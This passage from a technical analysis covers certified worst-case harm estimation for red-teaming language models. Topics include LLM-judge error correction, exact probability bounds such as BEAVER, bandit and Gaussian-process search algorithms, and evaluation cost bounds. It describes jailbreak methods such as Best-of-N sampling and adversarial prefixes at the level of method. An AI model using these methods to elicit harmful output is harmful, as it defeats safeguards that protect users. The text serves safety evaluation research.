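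In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) study a judge with a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 10%. Their judge grades answers as correct or incorrect, but the same algebra applies to harm. A model that never does harm would appear to do so 30% of the time. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 75%, and above that the judge understates the harm. In simulations with 1,000 judged outputs, ordinary confidence intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate. Corrected intervals, which also used 200 human labels to estimate the judge's error rates, contained it about 95% of the time.

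The correction also enlarges the statistical error, because it divides by 1 − FPR − FNR. For this judge the divisor is 0.6, so the radius of 0.050 in the four-cell example becomes 0.084 and the certificate rises from 0.226 to 0.293, even if the team knows the error rates exactly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the divisor is small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge in production that caught only about a fifth of failure patterns. When such a judge reports a rate of 0%, no rescaling can recover the missed failures, and the paper concludes that only independent human data can bound the true rate.

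Human labels may also be better used on the test itself. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough to give a corrected score with lower variance than a score from the same number of human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

What if the team doesn't know the error rates, but can defend a limit b on the judge's bias, so that |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ b at every input? Every upper limit on f must then rise by b and every lower limit must fall by b. The ceiling on the whole space goes up by b, and the error certificate, which is the difference between an upper and a lower limit, grows by 2b:

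ξ = L · r + 2w + 2b

For the four cells with 1,000 runs each, b = 0.05 raises the certificate from 0.226 to 0.326. More runs shrink w and smaller cells shrink r, but at this b the certificate can never fall below 0.10. The worst case occurs when the judge overstates the harm by b at the input that the team puts forward and understates it by b at the true worst input. A judge that overstated harm by the same amount everywhere would make the resulting ceiling on harm too high but leave the error certificate unchanged, because only judge error that varies between inputs interferes with finding the worst one.

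### How much judge error varies

Lee and colleagues' correction remains unbiased even if harm is more common in the test than in the human-labelled data, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both. This assumption is less likely to hold in a search for worst-case inputs, because the search moves between attacks, topics and styles of answer, which can change the judge's error rates.

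*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested the assumption by comparing four common safety judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs. The outputs came from five attack methods used on four open-weight models with 100 harmful requests. The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model under attack and the category of harm, and on average was only slightly better than chance. However, the labelled outputs were harder to judge than usual. The researchers labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, and they balanced harmful and harmless examples when comparing attacks and models. Most attack attempts end in refusals or irrelevant text that judges handle easily, so accuracy over all outputs would probably be much higher. Because of the selection, the study also does not show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed.

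It does show how unreliable an alarm can be. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless, which would make almost four in five alarms false. The paper gives the two percentages the other way round, so this figure needs caution. Style also affects judgments. The paper cites a 2025 study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

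Searching makes these errors worse, because a search for the highest judged score also finds inputs that the judge scores too high. The Best-of-N attack draws up to 10,000 responses per request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, then 10,000 responses from a perfectly safe model will produce about ten false alarms, and the attack will almost certainly count as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that false positives disproportionately inflate Best-of-N's success rate. It recommends scaling success rates by the judge's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. This correction is sensible for an average over many attacks, but a certificate needs a limit on the error at each tested input, which requires human labels from every kind of input that the search visits.

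### Computing the probability instead of sampling it

For a fixed prompt, a team with access to the model's token probabilities can sometimes avoid sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The possible responses form a tree, and f is the total probability of its harmful branches. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) bounds this total by exploring the tree with branch-and-bound.

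Their method requires a rule that can check a partial response, such as "contains no leaked email address". Once a partial response breaks the rule, every continuation breaks it too, so the program can count the whole branch as harmful without exploring it. The search works as follows:

1. Start with the empty response, which has probability 1 and is unfinished.
2. Take the unfinished response with the highest probability and run the model once to get the probabilities of all next tokens.
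3. Add the probability of continuations that break the rule to a harmful total H, and the probability of those that end the response without breaking it to a safe total S. Keep the rest as unfinished.
4. Report that f lies between H and 1 − S. Stop if the interval is narrow enough, and otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose a model has three possible first tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and C breaks the rule. After one run of the model, f is between 0.1 and 1. The program then expands A. After A, the response ends safely with probability 0.5, breaks the rule with probability 0.1 and continues safely with probability 0.4. H rises to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 and S to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so f is between 0.16 and 0.70. The remaining 0.54 belongs to unfinished responses. The program may discard unlikely branches to save memory, but it treats their probability as unresolved,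 so the interval remains valid.

This interval holds with certainty, given the rule and the model's probabilities, so it has no error probability δ, requires no union bound and stays valid whenever the search stops. Its upper end can replace p̂ᵢ + wᵢ in the noisy envelope.

Suresh and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models for leaked email addresses, insecure code, stereotypes and toxic text. They allowed at most 100 runs of the model per prompt, with each run giving the probabilities for one next token. They called a prompt risky if the program could prove that at least 10% of responses broke the rule. Microsoft's Phi-4 was risky on 57% of the email prompts but none of the stereotype or toxicity prompts. Low figures can also mean that the intervals were too wide to prove risk. Llama-3.2-3B looked like one of the safest models, but testing it took nearly the whole budget of runs on every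 task, and Suresh and colleagues suspect that tighter bounds would reveal more risk.

On six of the models, the program found 2.5 to 3.3 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with ten times the budget, except on the email task, where the two did about equally well. That sampling method adds up the probabilities of the distinct responses it draws, so repeated draws contribute nothing. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the program would do against an ordinary average with a Hoeffding interval.

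The responses in these tests were short, at most 16 tokens for the email task and 48 for stereotypes. Red teams usually worry about long answers, which have far more branches. The method also can't run on a model that returns only text. The rule that checks partial responses is still a judge, so if it misses a harmful phrase, the program computes an exact interval for the wrong quantity, and the 2b term remains.

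An interval that holds with certainty for one prompt also gives no information about the next prompt. To address this, Suresh and colleagues drew 50 adversarial prefixes at random from a fixed distribution and added each to the same request. For Llama-3.2-3B, the program proved 29 of the 50 combinations risky. The Clopper-Pearson interval puts the share of such prefixes in the whole distribution between 43% and 72%, with 95% confidence. This bounds how common risky prefixes are, but it doesn't bound how risky the worst one could be.

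## Which noisy search algorithms return a certificate?

The noisy envelope turns any set of repeated tests into an error certificate, however the team chose its inputs, so a search algorithm only has to decide which input to test next and when to rerun an old one. Most such algorithms come from research on bandits, problems in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Researchers judge these algorithms by their regret, which here means how far the value of the input they return falls below the true maximum. But a proof that regret will be small often can't serve as a certificate, and many of these algorithms stop without giving the user a number to rely on.

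### Branch-and-bound with random bounds

*A Branch and Bound Method for Stochastic Global Optimization* (Norkin, Pflug and Ruszczynski, 1996; journal version 1998) extends branch-and-bound to noisy functions. The method splits the space as the exact version does, but uses random estimates of each piece's upper and lower bounds. *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (Dimitrakakis, 2018) adapts it to planning under uncertainty and describes the basic loop, which takes one more sample for every current piece in each round, then splits the piece with the highest average upper bound.

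An upper bound on a whole piece has to come from somewhere, and it need not come from a Lipschitz constant. Let F(x, u) be the harm score at input x when the model runs with random seed u. Dimitrakakis uses an inequality which, in these terms, is

max over x of E[F(x, u)] ≤ E[ max over x of F(x, u) ]

To estimate the bound, a team would fix a seed, find the worst input in the piece for that seed, repeat with fresh seeds and average the results. For a language model, each of those inner searches is as hard to certify as the original one. The bound can also be very loose. Suppose a piece contains two prompts, one harmful on half of the seeds and the other harmful on the rest. Each has f = 0.5, but every seed makes one of them harmful, so the bound is 1.

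Norkin and colleagues prove that their method converges to the optimum with probability 1 if the search runs forever. They also derive random estimates of its accuracy. An upper bound estimated by averaging can fall below the true bound by chance, so the user needs a confidence radius around the estimate before it can serve as a certificate.

### Zooming and HOO

The zooming algorithm, which Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal introduced in 2008, assumes a known Lipschitz constant. It gives each tested input a confidence radius w and treats every input within distance w/L of it as covered. Each round has two steps:

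1. If some input is not covered, test it.
2. Otherwise, rerun the tested input with the highest value of p̂ + 2w.

Reruns shrink w, which uncovers some neighbours and forces new tests nearby, so the tests become dense only where the harm rate is high. Step 1 requires searching the whole space for uncovered inputs, and de Montbrun and Gerchinovitz describe zooming as computationally harder than methods that use a fixed partition.

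The original analysis bounds the total regret over all evaluations and gives the user no certificate. Shihab and colleagues' comparison of methods therefore lists zooming as having neither an optimality bound nor a principled stopping rule. But a user could get both with one subtraction. Once the whole space is covered, any input x lies within w/L of some tested input y, so f(x) ≤ f(y) + w ≤ p̂ + 2w. The highest value in step 2 is therefore an upper bound on f over the whole space, and subtracting the best guaranteed value from it gives an error certificate.

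HOO (hierarchical optimistic optimisation), by Bubeck, Munos, Stoltz and Szepesvári, divides the input space into nested cells and requires a known limit on how much f can vary inside a cell of each size near the maximum. A cell's upper bound is the average of all scores inside it, plus a confidence radius, plus the allowed variation. If all its sub-cells have lower bounds, the highest of those becomes the cell's bound. In each round, HOO starts with the whole space and repeatedly moves to the sub-cell with the highest bound until it reaches a cell with no tests, where it evaluates one input.

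HOO never has to run the same input twice, because it pools the scores of neighbouring inputs. If f varies as assumed, the bound on the whole space is again an upper bound on f. But a team that wants to name one input as the worst will usually have very few runs of that input, and would need more to guarantee its value.

### A regret bound with unknown constants

StoSOO drops the requirement of known smoothness. Valko, Carpentier and Munos (2013), in *Stochastic Simultaneous Optimistic Optimization*, assume only that some measure of distance exists under which f does not fall too fast around one of its maxima. The algorithm never has to know that measure. Like DIRECT, it works on cells of all sizes at once:

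1. Go through the partition from the largest cells to the smallest. At each size, take the unsplit cell with the highest upper limit, p̂ plus a confidence radius. (An untested cell counts as infinitely high.)
2. Skip this cell if its limit is below that of a larger cell that the search split earlier in the same pass.
3. If its centre has had fewer than k runs, run it once more. Otherwise split the cell.
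4. When the budget of n runs is gone, return the centre with the highest average among the smallest cells that the search has split.

The main theorem limits the regret with probability at least 1 − δ:

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ 2ε + V(H), where ε = √( ln(nk/δ) / (2k) )

Here V(h) bounds how far f can fall below its maximum within a cell that contains the maximum and results from h successive splits. H is a depth that the search is guaranteed to reach. It depends on V, on the near-optimality dimension, and on a constant for the size of the set of almost-worst inputs. The near-optimality dimension describes how fast that set shrinks as the tolerance tightens.

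A user can compute ε, but V(H) depends on the unknown function. A narrow spike between tests would make V(H) large even if the cells were small. The theorem would still be true, but the user could not tell that its right-hand side was large. De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz note that an algorithm without certificates may have found a near-maximum, but its user has no observable proof of this.

They also show that only the unknown constants prevent a regret bound from serving as a certificate. If a team could justify an upper limit on the evaluation budget needed to optimise any function in a stated class to within ε, the program could report a trivial certificate until it passed that limit, and ε from then on.

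For StoSOO, even the computable part of the bound, 2ε, is large at realistic budgets. The recommended settings are k = n/ln³(n) and δ = 1/√n. With 10,000 runs, these give k = 13 and 2ε = 1.59, which doesn't constrain a probability because probabilities never exceed 1. With a million runs, 2ε is about 0.37.

StoSOO still searched well in Valko and colleagues' experiments. On a "garland" function, which has many sharp peaks and is not Lipschitz for any L, its regret fell as the budget grew. On a smoother function, it did as well as a noisy version of DOO that was given the better of two valid descriptions of the smoothness.

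### Certified MF-DOO

De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz start from a problem without randomness. The user chooses an accuracy a and receives a number y with |y − f(x)| ≤ a. The error can be anything within that limit, including whatever would mislead the search most, and a smaller a takes more resources. Their algorithm, certified MF-DOO (MF stands for multi-fidelity, because evaluations can differ in accuracy), assumes that L is known. It runs the earlier certified cell-splitting search but evaluates each new cell of radius r with accuracy a = L · r. A cell's bound becomes y + L · r + a, and the algorithm returns the input with the highest guaranteed value, y − a. The certificate is the highest bound minus that value.

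With a = L · r, the cell with the highest bound has an upper limit of y + 2a and a lower limit of y − a. So once the search selects a cell with accuracy a, the certificate is at most 3a.

The noisy version replaces each evaluation with the average of a batch of runs, whose size follows the matching rule from the previous section. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average is within the error allowed in the bounded-error problem, so the search behaves as it would there and every certificate it reports is valid. The user must also supply a bound on the spread of the noise, which always exists for scores between 0 and 1.

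The four-cell example shows the effect of making few runs in big cells. With L = 1 and δ = 0.05, the rule requires 242 runs in each cell of radius 0.125. If the averages are again 0.10, 0.22, 0.45 and 0.30, the highest upper limit is 0.70, the best guaranteed value is 0.325 and the certificate is 0.375. The search then splits the third cell and makes 1,122 runs in each half. If those averages are 0.40 and 0.47, the highest upper limit falls to 0.595, the best guaranteed value rises to 0.4075 and the certificate falls to 0.1875. This takes 3,212 runs in total. Making 1,000 runs in each of the original four cells took 4,000 and gave a certificate of 0.226.

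The allowed error a can also cover a judge's bias of up to b, but only while a is larger than b. Because a shrinks as the cells do, the team has to stop splitting cells once a falls to b.

### Certificate-Guided Pruning

Certificate-Guided Pruning (CGP), which Shihab and colleagues posted as a preprint in January 2026, gives the user the active set itself. The user supplies L, the noise level σ, a total budget T and an error probability δ. Each round has three steps:

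1. Compute the noisy envelope U and the best guaranteed value ℓ. The active set is A = {x : U(x) ≥ ℓ}.
2. Test the active input with the highest score, U(x) minus L times the distance from x to the nearest tested input.
3. Rerun the tested inputs in A whose confidence radius is above a target, which falls in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds. An input with radius w and target w₀ gets (w/w₀)² extra runs, rounded up.

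The program returns the active set A and the input with the highest average. Anyone with the test results can check whether an input is in A by computing U there. With probability at least 1 − δ, A contains every worst-case input. This holds whichever inputs the program tested, so a poor choice in step 2 can waste runs but does not invalidate the guarantee. One variant, CGP-Hybrid, can therefore switch to a different optimiser for the remaining search inside A when f looks smooth there.

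As with any noisy search, returning the input with the highest lower confidence limit would be safer, because the certificate max U − ℓ applies to that input. Step 3 keeps the confidence radii similar, so the choice will seldom matter much.

Step 2 has a more serious problem. Shihab and colleagues say that the distance term encourages coverage, but it is subtracted, so it favours inputs close to earlier tests. In fact no untested input can ever score higher than the best tested one. U rises by at most L times the distance travelled, so if y is the nearest tested input to x, then

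U(x) − L · d(x, y) ≤ U(y)

and U(y) is the score of y itself. On the dial with five exact readings and L = 0.5, the highest peak of the envelope, at x = 0.57, scores 0.145 − 0.035 = 0.11. The setting x = 0.5 has already been tested and also scores 0.11, as does everything between 0.46 and 0.57. The Piyavskii-Shubert rule would go straight to the peak, while the rule as printed is indifferent between the peak and a repeat of the old test. The experiments used a randomised optimiser to maximise the score, so they may have depended on how it broke ties, or the code may differ from the formula. In the reported tests, removing the distance term made the results worse.

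### Is every term of the shrinkage bound computable?

CGP's main theorem limits the volume of the active set. It assumes that the inputs within ε of the maximum fill a volume of at most C · ε^(d − α), where d is the number of dimensions and α is this paper's version of the near-optimality dimension. Then, if all the confidence intervals hold,

Vol(A) ≤ C · ( 2(β + L · η) + γ )^(d − α)

Here β is the largest confidence radius at any tested input in A, η is the largest distance from a point of A to its nearest test, and γ = max f − ℓ. The proof runs as follows:

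1. At any x, the envelope exceeds f(x) by at most 2(w + L · d(x, y)) for every tested input y with confidence radius w.
2. In the active set, this excess is at most 2(β + L · η). (Strictly, this requires the nearest tested input to be active, or β to include the inactive ones.)
3. If x is in A, then U(x) ≥ ℓ = max f − γ. So f(x) is at least max f − 2(β + L · η) − γ.
4. All of A therefore lies among the inputs within that distance of the maximum, and the assumption limits their volume.

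Shihab and colleagues state that β, η and γ can all be computed during the run. This is true of β, and of η with enough geometry, but γ contains max f, the unknown value the search is meant to find.

γ is unknown, but the envelope U lies above f, so γ ≤ max U − ℓ, which the user can compute. This bound is already the error certificate. The paper's stopping criterion would add 2(β + L · η) to it, which only makes it looser, so the user can decide when to stop from max U − ℓ alone. C and α are also unknown, so although the theorem explains why the active set should shrink, the user can't calculate the set's size from the theorem. The program instead estimates the set's volume directly, by checking points on a grid or at random.

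A small volume does not imply a small error either, a limitation noted in the paper's appendix. In ten dimensions, a cube that fills 5% of the unit cube has sides of length 0.74, so an active set of that volume could still cover about three quarters of the range of every setting.

### Local certificates

The number of tests needed to cover the active set grows exponentially with the dimension, and Shihab and colleagues call plain CGP intractable above 15 dimensions. Their trust-region variant, CGP-TR, searches a few small regions instead. The recommended settings are five regions with an initial radius of 0.2. In each round, CGP-TR picks the region where the envelope is highest and runs CGP inside it. It doubles a region's radius after an improvement and halves it after ten tests without one, down to a minimum of 0.01. It replaces a region with a new one elsewhere only if max U over the region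 is below ℓ, which shows that the worst input is not there.

Each region gets a local certificate, which limits how much worse the region's worst input can be than the worst one the search found. The rest of the space gets no guarantee. In 60 dimensions, even a cube with sides of 0.4 fills only about 10⁻²⁴ of the unit cube, so five such regions leave almost all of the space uncovered.

The search can also lose the worst input after a region contains it, although the paper argues that it cannot. Halving the radius can exclude that input. If the worst input is 0.15 from the centre of a region with radius 0.2, it falls outside when the radius drops to 0.1. Only an input within 0.01 of the centre, the minimum radius, is safe from halving. The rule for abandoning regions does not lose the worst input if it uses the true maximum of U over the region. However, a heuristic optimiser may stop at a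 lower value, and the program could then abandon a region that it should have kept.

### CGP's benchmark results

Shihab and colleagues ran CGP on standard optimisation benchmarks with 2 to 100 dimensions. They count twelve benchmarks but name eleven. Most are mathematical test functions. The others include tuning the settings of a digit classifier, designing a neural network and controlling simulated machines, such as a Mars rover with 60 waypoint parameters. All the experiments searched for high performance rather than failures, and none involved red-teaming. The noise level was 0.1, and each method had 30 runs per benchmark.

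This table gives the average regret after 200 evaluations, in hundredths. The best competing method in every row is TuRBO or HEBO, both built on Gaussian processes.

| Benchmark | Dimensions | CGP | CGP-Hybrid | Best rival | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Branin | 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 12.1 |
| Rosenbrock | 4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 14.2 |
| Levy | 5 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 18.7 |
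| Hartmann | 6 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 15.3 |
| Classifier settings | 6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 11.2 |
| Ackley | 10 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 22.4 |

On the three problems with 36 to 100 dimensions, CGP-TR had 7 to 10% less regret than TuRBO after 500 evaluations.

These figures show that CGP is a competitive search method, but they give little information about its certificates. Regret measures the true quality of the returned input, and a program can return an excellent input with an invalid guarantee. The Needle function, for example, is 1 minus the square root of the distance to the peak, so it becomes infinitely steep at the peak. No Lipschitz constant is valid there, so no proof supports any of CGP's certificates on this benchmark.

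The early-stopping experiment on Hartmann comes closest to testing the certificates. Stopping when the active set fell below 10% of the space took 82 evaluations on average instead of 200, and regret rose from 0.029 to 0.038. Stopping when the gap bound, 2(β + L · η) + γ, fell below 0.05 took 134 evaluations, which conflicts with the paper's formula for the confidence radius. With σ = 0.1 and T = 200, even 134 runs at a single input would leave 2β at about 0.06 or more for any δ, above the 0.05 threshold. The program must have used narrower intervals than those in the proof, or a different gap bound.

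### Gaussian-process search

The main alternative models f as a Gaussian process. The user chooses a kernel k(x, y), which specifies how strongly f(x) and f(y) are correlated. From the test results, the model computes a fitted value m(x) and a standard deviation s(x) at every input, tested or not. Srinivas, Krause, Kakade and Seeger used this model in a search method called GP-UCB, which always tests the input with the highest m(x) + c · s(x) for some multiplier c. It retests an input only when that input still has the highest sum.

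Level-set estimation uses the same intervals to classify inputs against a threshold t. It labels an input dangerous when m − c · s is above t and safe when m + c · s is below t, then tests the most uncertain of the undecided inputs. If it labels every input safe, the result is a coverage certificate at level t.

How far either method can be trusted depends on c. De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz note that GP-UCB has regret bounds under both Bayesian and deterministic assumptions. Under the Bayesian one, f is a random draw from the process, and the probability in the guarantee covers the draw as well as the noise. The 95% in the plutonium storage study was of this sort. The deterministic assumption treats f as fixed, and says that its norm under the kernel, a measure of how large and how wiggly it is, is at most a known number B. Then, with high probability,

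|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ (B + noise term) · s(x) for every x

and the highest upper limit minus the best lower limit is a valid error certificate.

A common choice of kernel is the squared-exponential, k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/(2λ²)), where λ is the length-scale over which f varies. If λ = 0.5, B = 1 and there is no noise, the assumption implies that f is Lipschitz with L = B/λ = 2. At a distance of 0.1 from a single test, the Lipschitz bound allows f to change by up to 0.20, and the Gaussian-process interval has almost the same half-width, 0.198. But halfway between two tests 0.2 apart, the half-width is only 0.028, because the bound B on the norm also limits how sharply f can bend. This is why Gaussian processes can need far fewer tests on smooth functions. However, the method doesn't avoid the problem of justifying a Lipschitz constant, because a team that could defend B and λ could also defend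 L = B/λ.

If the norm bound B is too small, the interval can miss the true value, and the team cannot detect this from the test results. For any untested input x, there is a function of norm 1 that is zero at every tested input and equals s(x) at x. So if the team assumed B = 1 and the true norm is 3, f can agree with the fitted curve at every tested input and differ from it by 3 · s(x) at x. With s(x) = 0.1, the interval extends 0.1 either side of the fitted value, but the true value may be 0.3 away.

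A wrong kernel can be worse. If the true length-scale is 0.1, the half-width at a distance of 0.1 from a single test should be 0.80, but a team that assumed a length-scale of 0.5 would report 0.20. Raising B can't always fix this. A squared-exponential bump of length-scale 0.1 has an infinite norm under the kernel with length-scale 0.5, so no value of B is valid for it. Choosing too short a length-scale is safer, because the intervals remain valid if the team also raises B enough, though they are wider, much as they are when L is too large.

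Programs usually fit the kernel to the test results, which cannot reveal a spike between tests. Many also choose c to make the search perform well. The version of GP-UCB that Shihab and colleagues compared with CGP sets c from only the round number and δ, not B, so its intervals have no deterministic guarantee.

### Comparison

| Method | What the user must know | Next input | Repeats a test | What the user gets |
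|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic branch-and-bound | A way to estimate bounds on each piece | Inside the piece with the highest average upper bound | Adds a sample for every piece each round | Convergence in the limit and random accuracy estimates |
| Zooming | L | Any uncovered input | When everything is covered, at the highest p̂ + 2w | A regret bound; a certificate takes one subtraction |
| HOO | Limits on variation within cells | In the untested cell at the end of the path of highest bounds | Not required; pools scores within cells | A regret bound; a ceiling on f, but few runs at any one input |
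| StoSOO | A partition, but no smoothness constant | Centre of the most promising cell of each size | Up to k runs before a split | An input and a regret bound with unknown constants |
| Certified MF-DOO, noisy version | L and a limit on the noise | Centres of the pieces of the cell with the highest bound | One batch per cell, larger for smaller cells | An input and a valid error certificate at every stage |
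| CGP | L and a limit on the noise | Active input with the highest score | When an active input's radius exceeds the target | An input and the active set; max U − ℓ gives the error certificate |
| CGP-TR | L and a limit on the noise | Inside the region where U is highest | As in CGP | An input and a certificate for its region only |
| GP-UCB | Kernel, B and a limit on the noise | Highest m + c · s | When an old input is still highest | An input; a certificate if c, B and the kernel are valid |
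| Level-set estimation | Kernel, B, a limit on the noise and a threshold | The most uncertain undecided input | When an old input is still the most uncertain | A map of safe and dangerous inputs, under the same conditions |

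## How many evaluations does a certificate cost?

A certified search can stop once its error certificate ξ falls below a target ε. The number of tests this takes depends on the shape of f. In the earlier example, where the harm rate is 5% at every input, a single test finds a maximiser. But Bachoc and colleagues show that certifying it takes on the order of (L/ε)^d tests, where d is the number of settings that describe an input.

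Suppose again that tests are exact, that each setting runs from 0 to 1, and that the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one setting (the sup norm). With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, every input must be within 0.01 of a tested one. This takes 50 tests for one setting, 2,500 for two and about 312 million for five.

### The hidden bump

No way of choosing inputs can work with fewer evaluations. Suppose a team tests some inputs, gets a reading of 0.05 on each, and reports one of them as the worst with a certificate of ε.

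1. Suppose that a ball around some input z, with a radius r greater than ε/L, contains no tested input.
2. Let g be the function that equals f outside the ball and rises inside it at slope L, so that g(z) = 0.05 + L · r.
3. The function g changes by at most L times the distance travelled, so the Lipschitz assumption allows it.
4. It also agrees with f at every tested input. If g were the true risk function, the team would have chosen the same tests, seen the same readings and reported the same certificate.
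5. But the reported input would then fall short of the maximum by L · r, which is more than ε. The certificate would be false.

A valid certificate therefore requires a test in every ball of radius greater than ε/L. The packing number N(S, s) is the largest number of points that fit in a set S while staying more than s apart. If points are more than 2ε/L apart, the balls around them don't overlap and each ball needs its own test, so the certificate takes at least N(S, 2ε/L) tests. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, 50 such points fit on the unit interval and 50^d fit in d dimensions. The grid above uses the same number of tests, so it is optimal for a flat f.

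The argument assumes that the reported input lies outside the ball, but a team could report an untested input inside it. Bachoc and colleagues cover this case by leaving two balls untested and lowering the function around the reported input instead of adding a bump.

If f is not flat, the bump needs a smaller slope. A slope of L − Lip(f), where Lip(f) is the smallest valid Lipschitz constant of f, keeps the total slope within L. At an input whose harm rate is Δ below the maximum, the bump has to rise by more than Δ + ε to break the certificate, so its radius must be more than (Δ + ε)/(L − Lip(f)). Tests can therefore be further apart where f is low.

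This argument holds however the team chose its inputs. Even a developer who knew f exactly would need this many tests to convince a regulator who accepts only the value of L. If no certificate were required, that developer would need only one test, at the maximum of f.

### The cost as an integral

A reading at x that is Δ below the maximum also rules out every input within Δ/L of x as the worst. The number of tests that a search needs per unit of volume near x is therefore roughly (L/(Δ + ε))^d, and adding this up over the space gives the main result of Bachoc and colleagues. With exact evaluations, the number of tests is nearly proportional to

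∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)^d

The number of evaluations the certified cell-splitting search needs is at most a constant times this integral. Every certified algorithm needs at least another constant times the integral, divided by a factor that grows like log(1/ε). The result requires the input space to have some volume around each of its points, which excludes isolated points and needle-sharp corners. In 1991, Hansen, Jaumard and Lu proved the upper bound for one setting and wrote that extending their results to several settings appeared difficult.

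For a flat f, the integrand is 1/ε^d everywhere, which is the largest value it can take. For a peaked f, it is that large only near the peak. Take a harm rate of 0.9 at the centre of the space that falls by 0.5 per unit of distance, with L = 1. The integral then has these values:

| Settings | ε | Flat f | Peaked f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 73 |
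| 2 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 145 |

With two settings, making the certificate ten times tighter takes a hundred times as many evaluations for the flat function, but only about twice as many for the peaked one.

The lower bound also contains the factor (1 − Lip(f)/L)^d, which is zero if L is exactly the smallest valid constant. In that case, very few tests can be enough. Suppose f equals L times the distance from the centre of a ball, and the first test is at the centre. The upper envelope then coincides with f, the second test lands on the edge, where f is highest, and the certificate is zero after two tests. Bachoc and colleagues regard this as a curiosity, since teams rarely know the smallest valid constant. With only one setting, the lower bound holds even when L is exact.

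### Counting by layers

The same cost can be written as a sum, which is easier to extend to noisy tests. Divide the inputs into layers according to how far they fall short of the maximum. Layer k contains the inputs whose shortfall is between εₖ and 2εₖ, and εₖ halves from one layer to the next until it reaches ε (the last layer may be narrower). Let S be the set of inputs within ε of the maximum. The cost is then of the order of

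N(S, ε/L) + the sum over k of N(layer k, εₖ/L)

For the peaked function with two settings, each layer is a square ring around the peak. The rings shrink at the same rate as the required spacing, so no layer needs more than 64 points. The flat function has no layers because every input is in S, which needs about (L/ε)^d points.

The first term accounts for the extra evaluations that the certificate requires. Bachoc and colleagues show that the same search without a certificate needs at most a constant times the sum over the layers, plus one test. For a constant function, that sum is zero. For an isolated peak, S is small, and the certificate adds little to the number of evaluations the search needs.

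The near-optimality dimension summarises this in one number, the smallest exponent D for which N(S, ε/L) grows no faster than a constant times (1/ε)^D as ε shrinks. The shrinkage bound of Shihab and colleagues limits the volume of S instead. Its α usually equals D, because the volume of S is roughly the number of points that fit in S times (ε/L)^d.

Suppose f has a single maximum and decreases from it in proportion to distance raised to the power p. Then S is a ball of radius proportional to ε^(1/p), and the near-optimality dimension is d − d/p. This is 0 for a pointed peak (p = 1) and d/2 for a rounded one (p = 2), and it approaches d as the top gets flatter. Shihab and colleagues give the dimension as d/p, which conflicts with their definition except at p = 2. Their formula gives d for a pointed peak, which would make it as hard as a flat function.

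These exponents describe how f behaves at very small ε, but f can behave differently at larger ε. De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz give the example of a flat plateau with sloping sides. At moderate ε, the search only has to find the plateau, which takes few evaluations. At smaller ε, it has to check the whole plateau for bumps, and the number of evaluations grows like (L/ε)^d. A family of jailbreaks that all work about equally well would form such a plateau.

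For ten settings and cells that halve along every side, the constants in Bachoc and colleagues' proofs leave a factor of more than 10³³ between the upper and lower bounds. A team can use their theorem to see how the number of evaluations grows as ε shrinks, but not to decide what budget to request. For that, it is better to work out a specific case directly, as we do below for a flat f.

### The cost with noise

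When tests are noisy, each one has to be an average of repeated runs. To recognise that an input belongs to layer k, the search needs to know f there to within about εₖ, which takes about 1/εₖ² runs. Each term of the sum therefore gets multiplied by its own number of runs:

N(S, ε/L)/ε² + the sum over k of N(layer k, εₖ/L)/εₖ²

De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the noisy version of their algorithm needs no more than about this many runs, leaving out constants and logarithms. As an integral, the exponent rises from d to d + 2, which confirms a conjecture by Bachoc and colleagues:

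∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)^(d + 2)

| Shape of f at its maximum | Near-optimality dimension | Exact tests | Noisy runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | d | (1/ε)^d | (1/ε)^(d + 2) |
| Rounded peak | d/2 | (1/ε)^(d/2) | (1/ε)^(d/2 + 2) |
| Pointed peak | 0 | log(1/ε) | (1/ε)² |

De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz prove a nearly matching lower bound only for the bounded-error version of the problem, in which the error can mask a bump even at a tested input if the bump is no higher than the allowed error. Random noise is easier to handle because it averages out, and they leave open how many runs each particular f requires in that case. Shihab and colleagues state a weaker kind of lower bound for random noise. For every α above zero, some function takes on the order of (1/ε)^(2 + α) runs, even to find a near-maximum without a certificate.

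Shihab and colleagues also estimated α from how quickly the active set shrank in their experiments. They report 2.4 for the 6-dimensional Hartmann function, 3.2 for the 10-dimensional Ackley function and 8.4 for the 60-dimensional Mars rover problem. These values are far below d, but at ε = 0.1, (1/ε)^8.4 is still about 250 million, ignoring constants and repeated runs. The rover experiment used 500 evaluations.

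### A worked example for a flat harm rate

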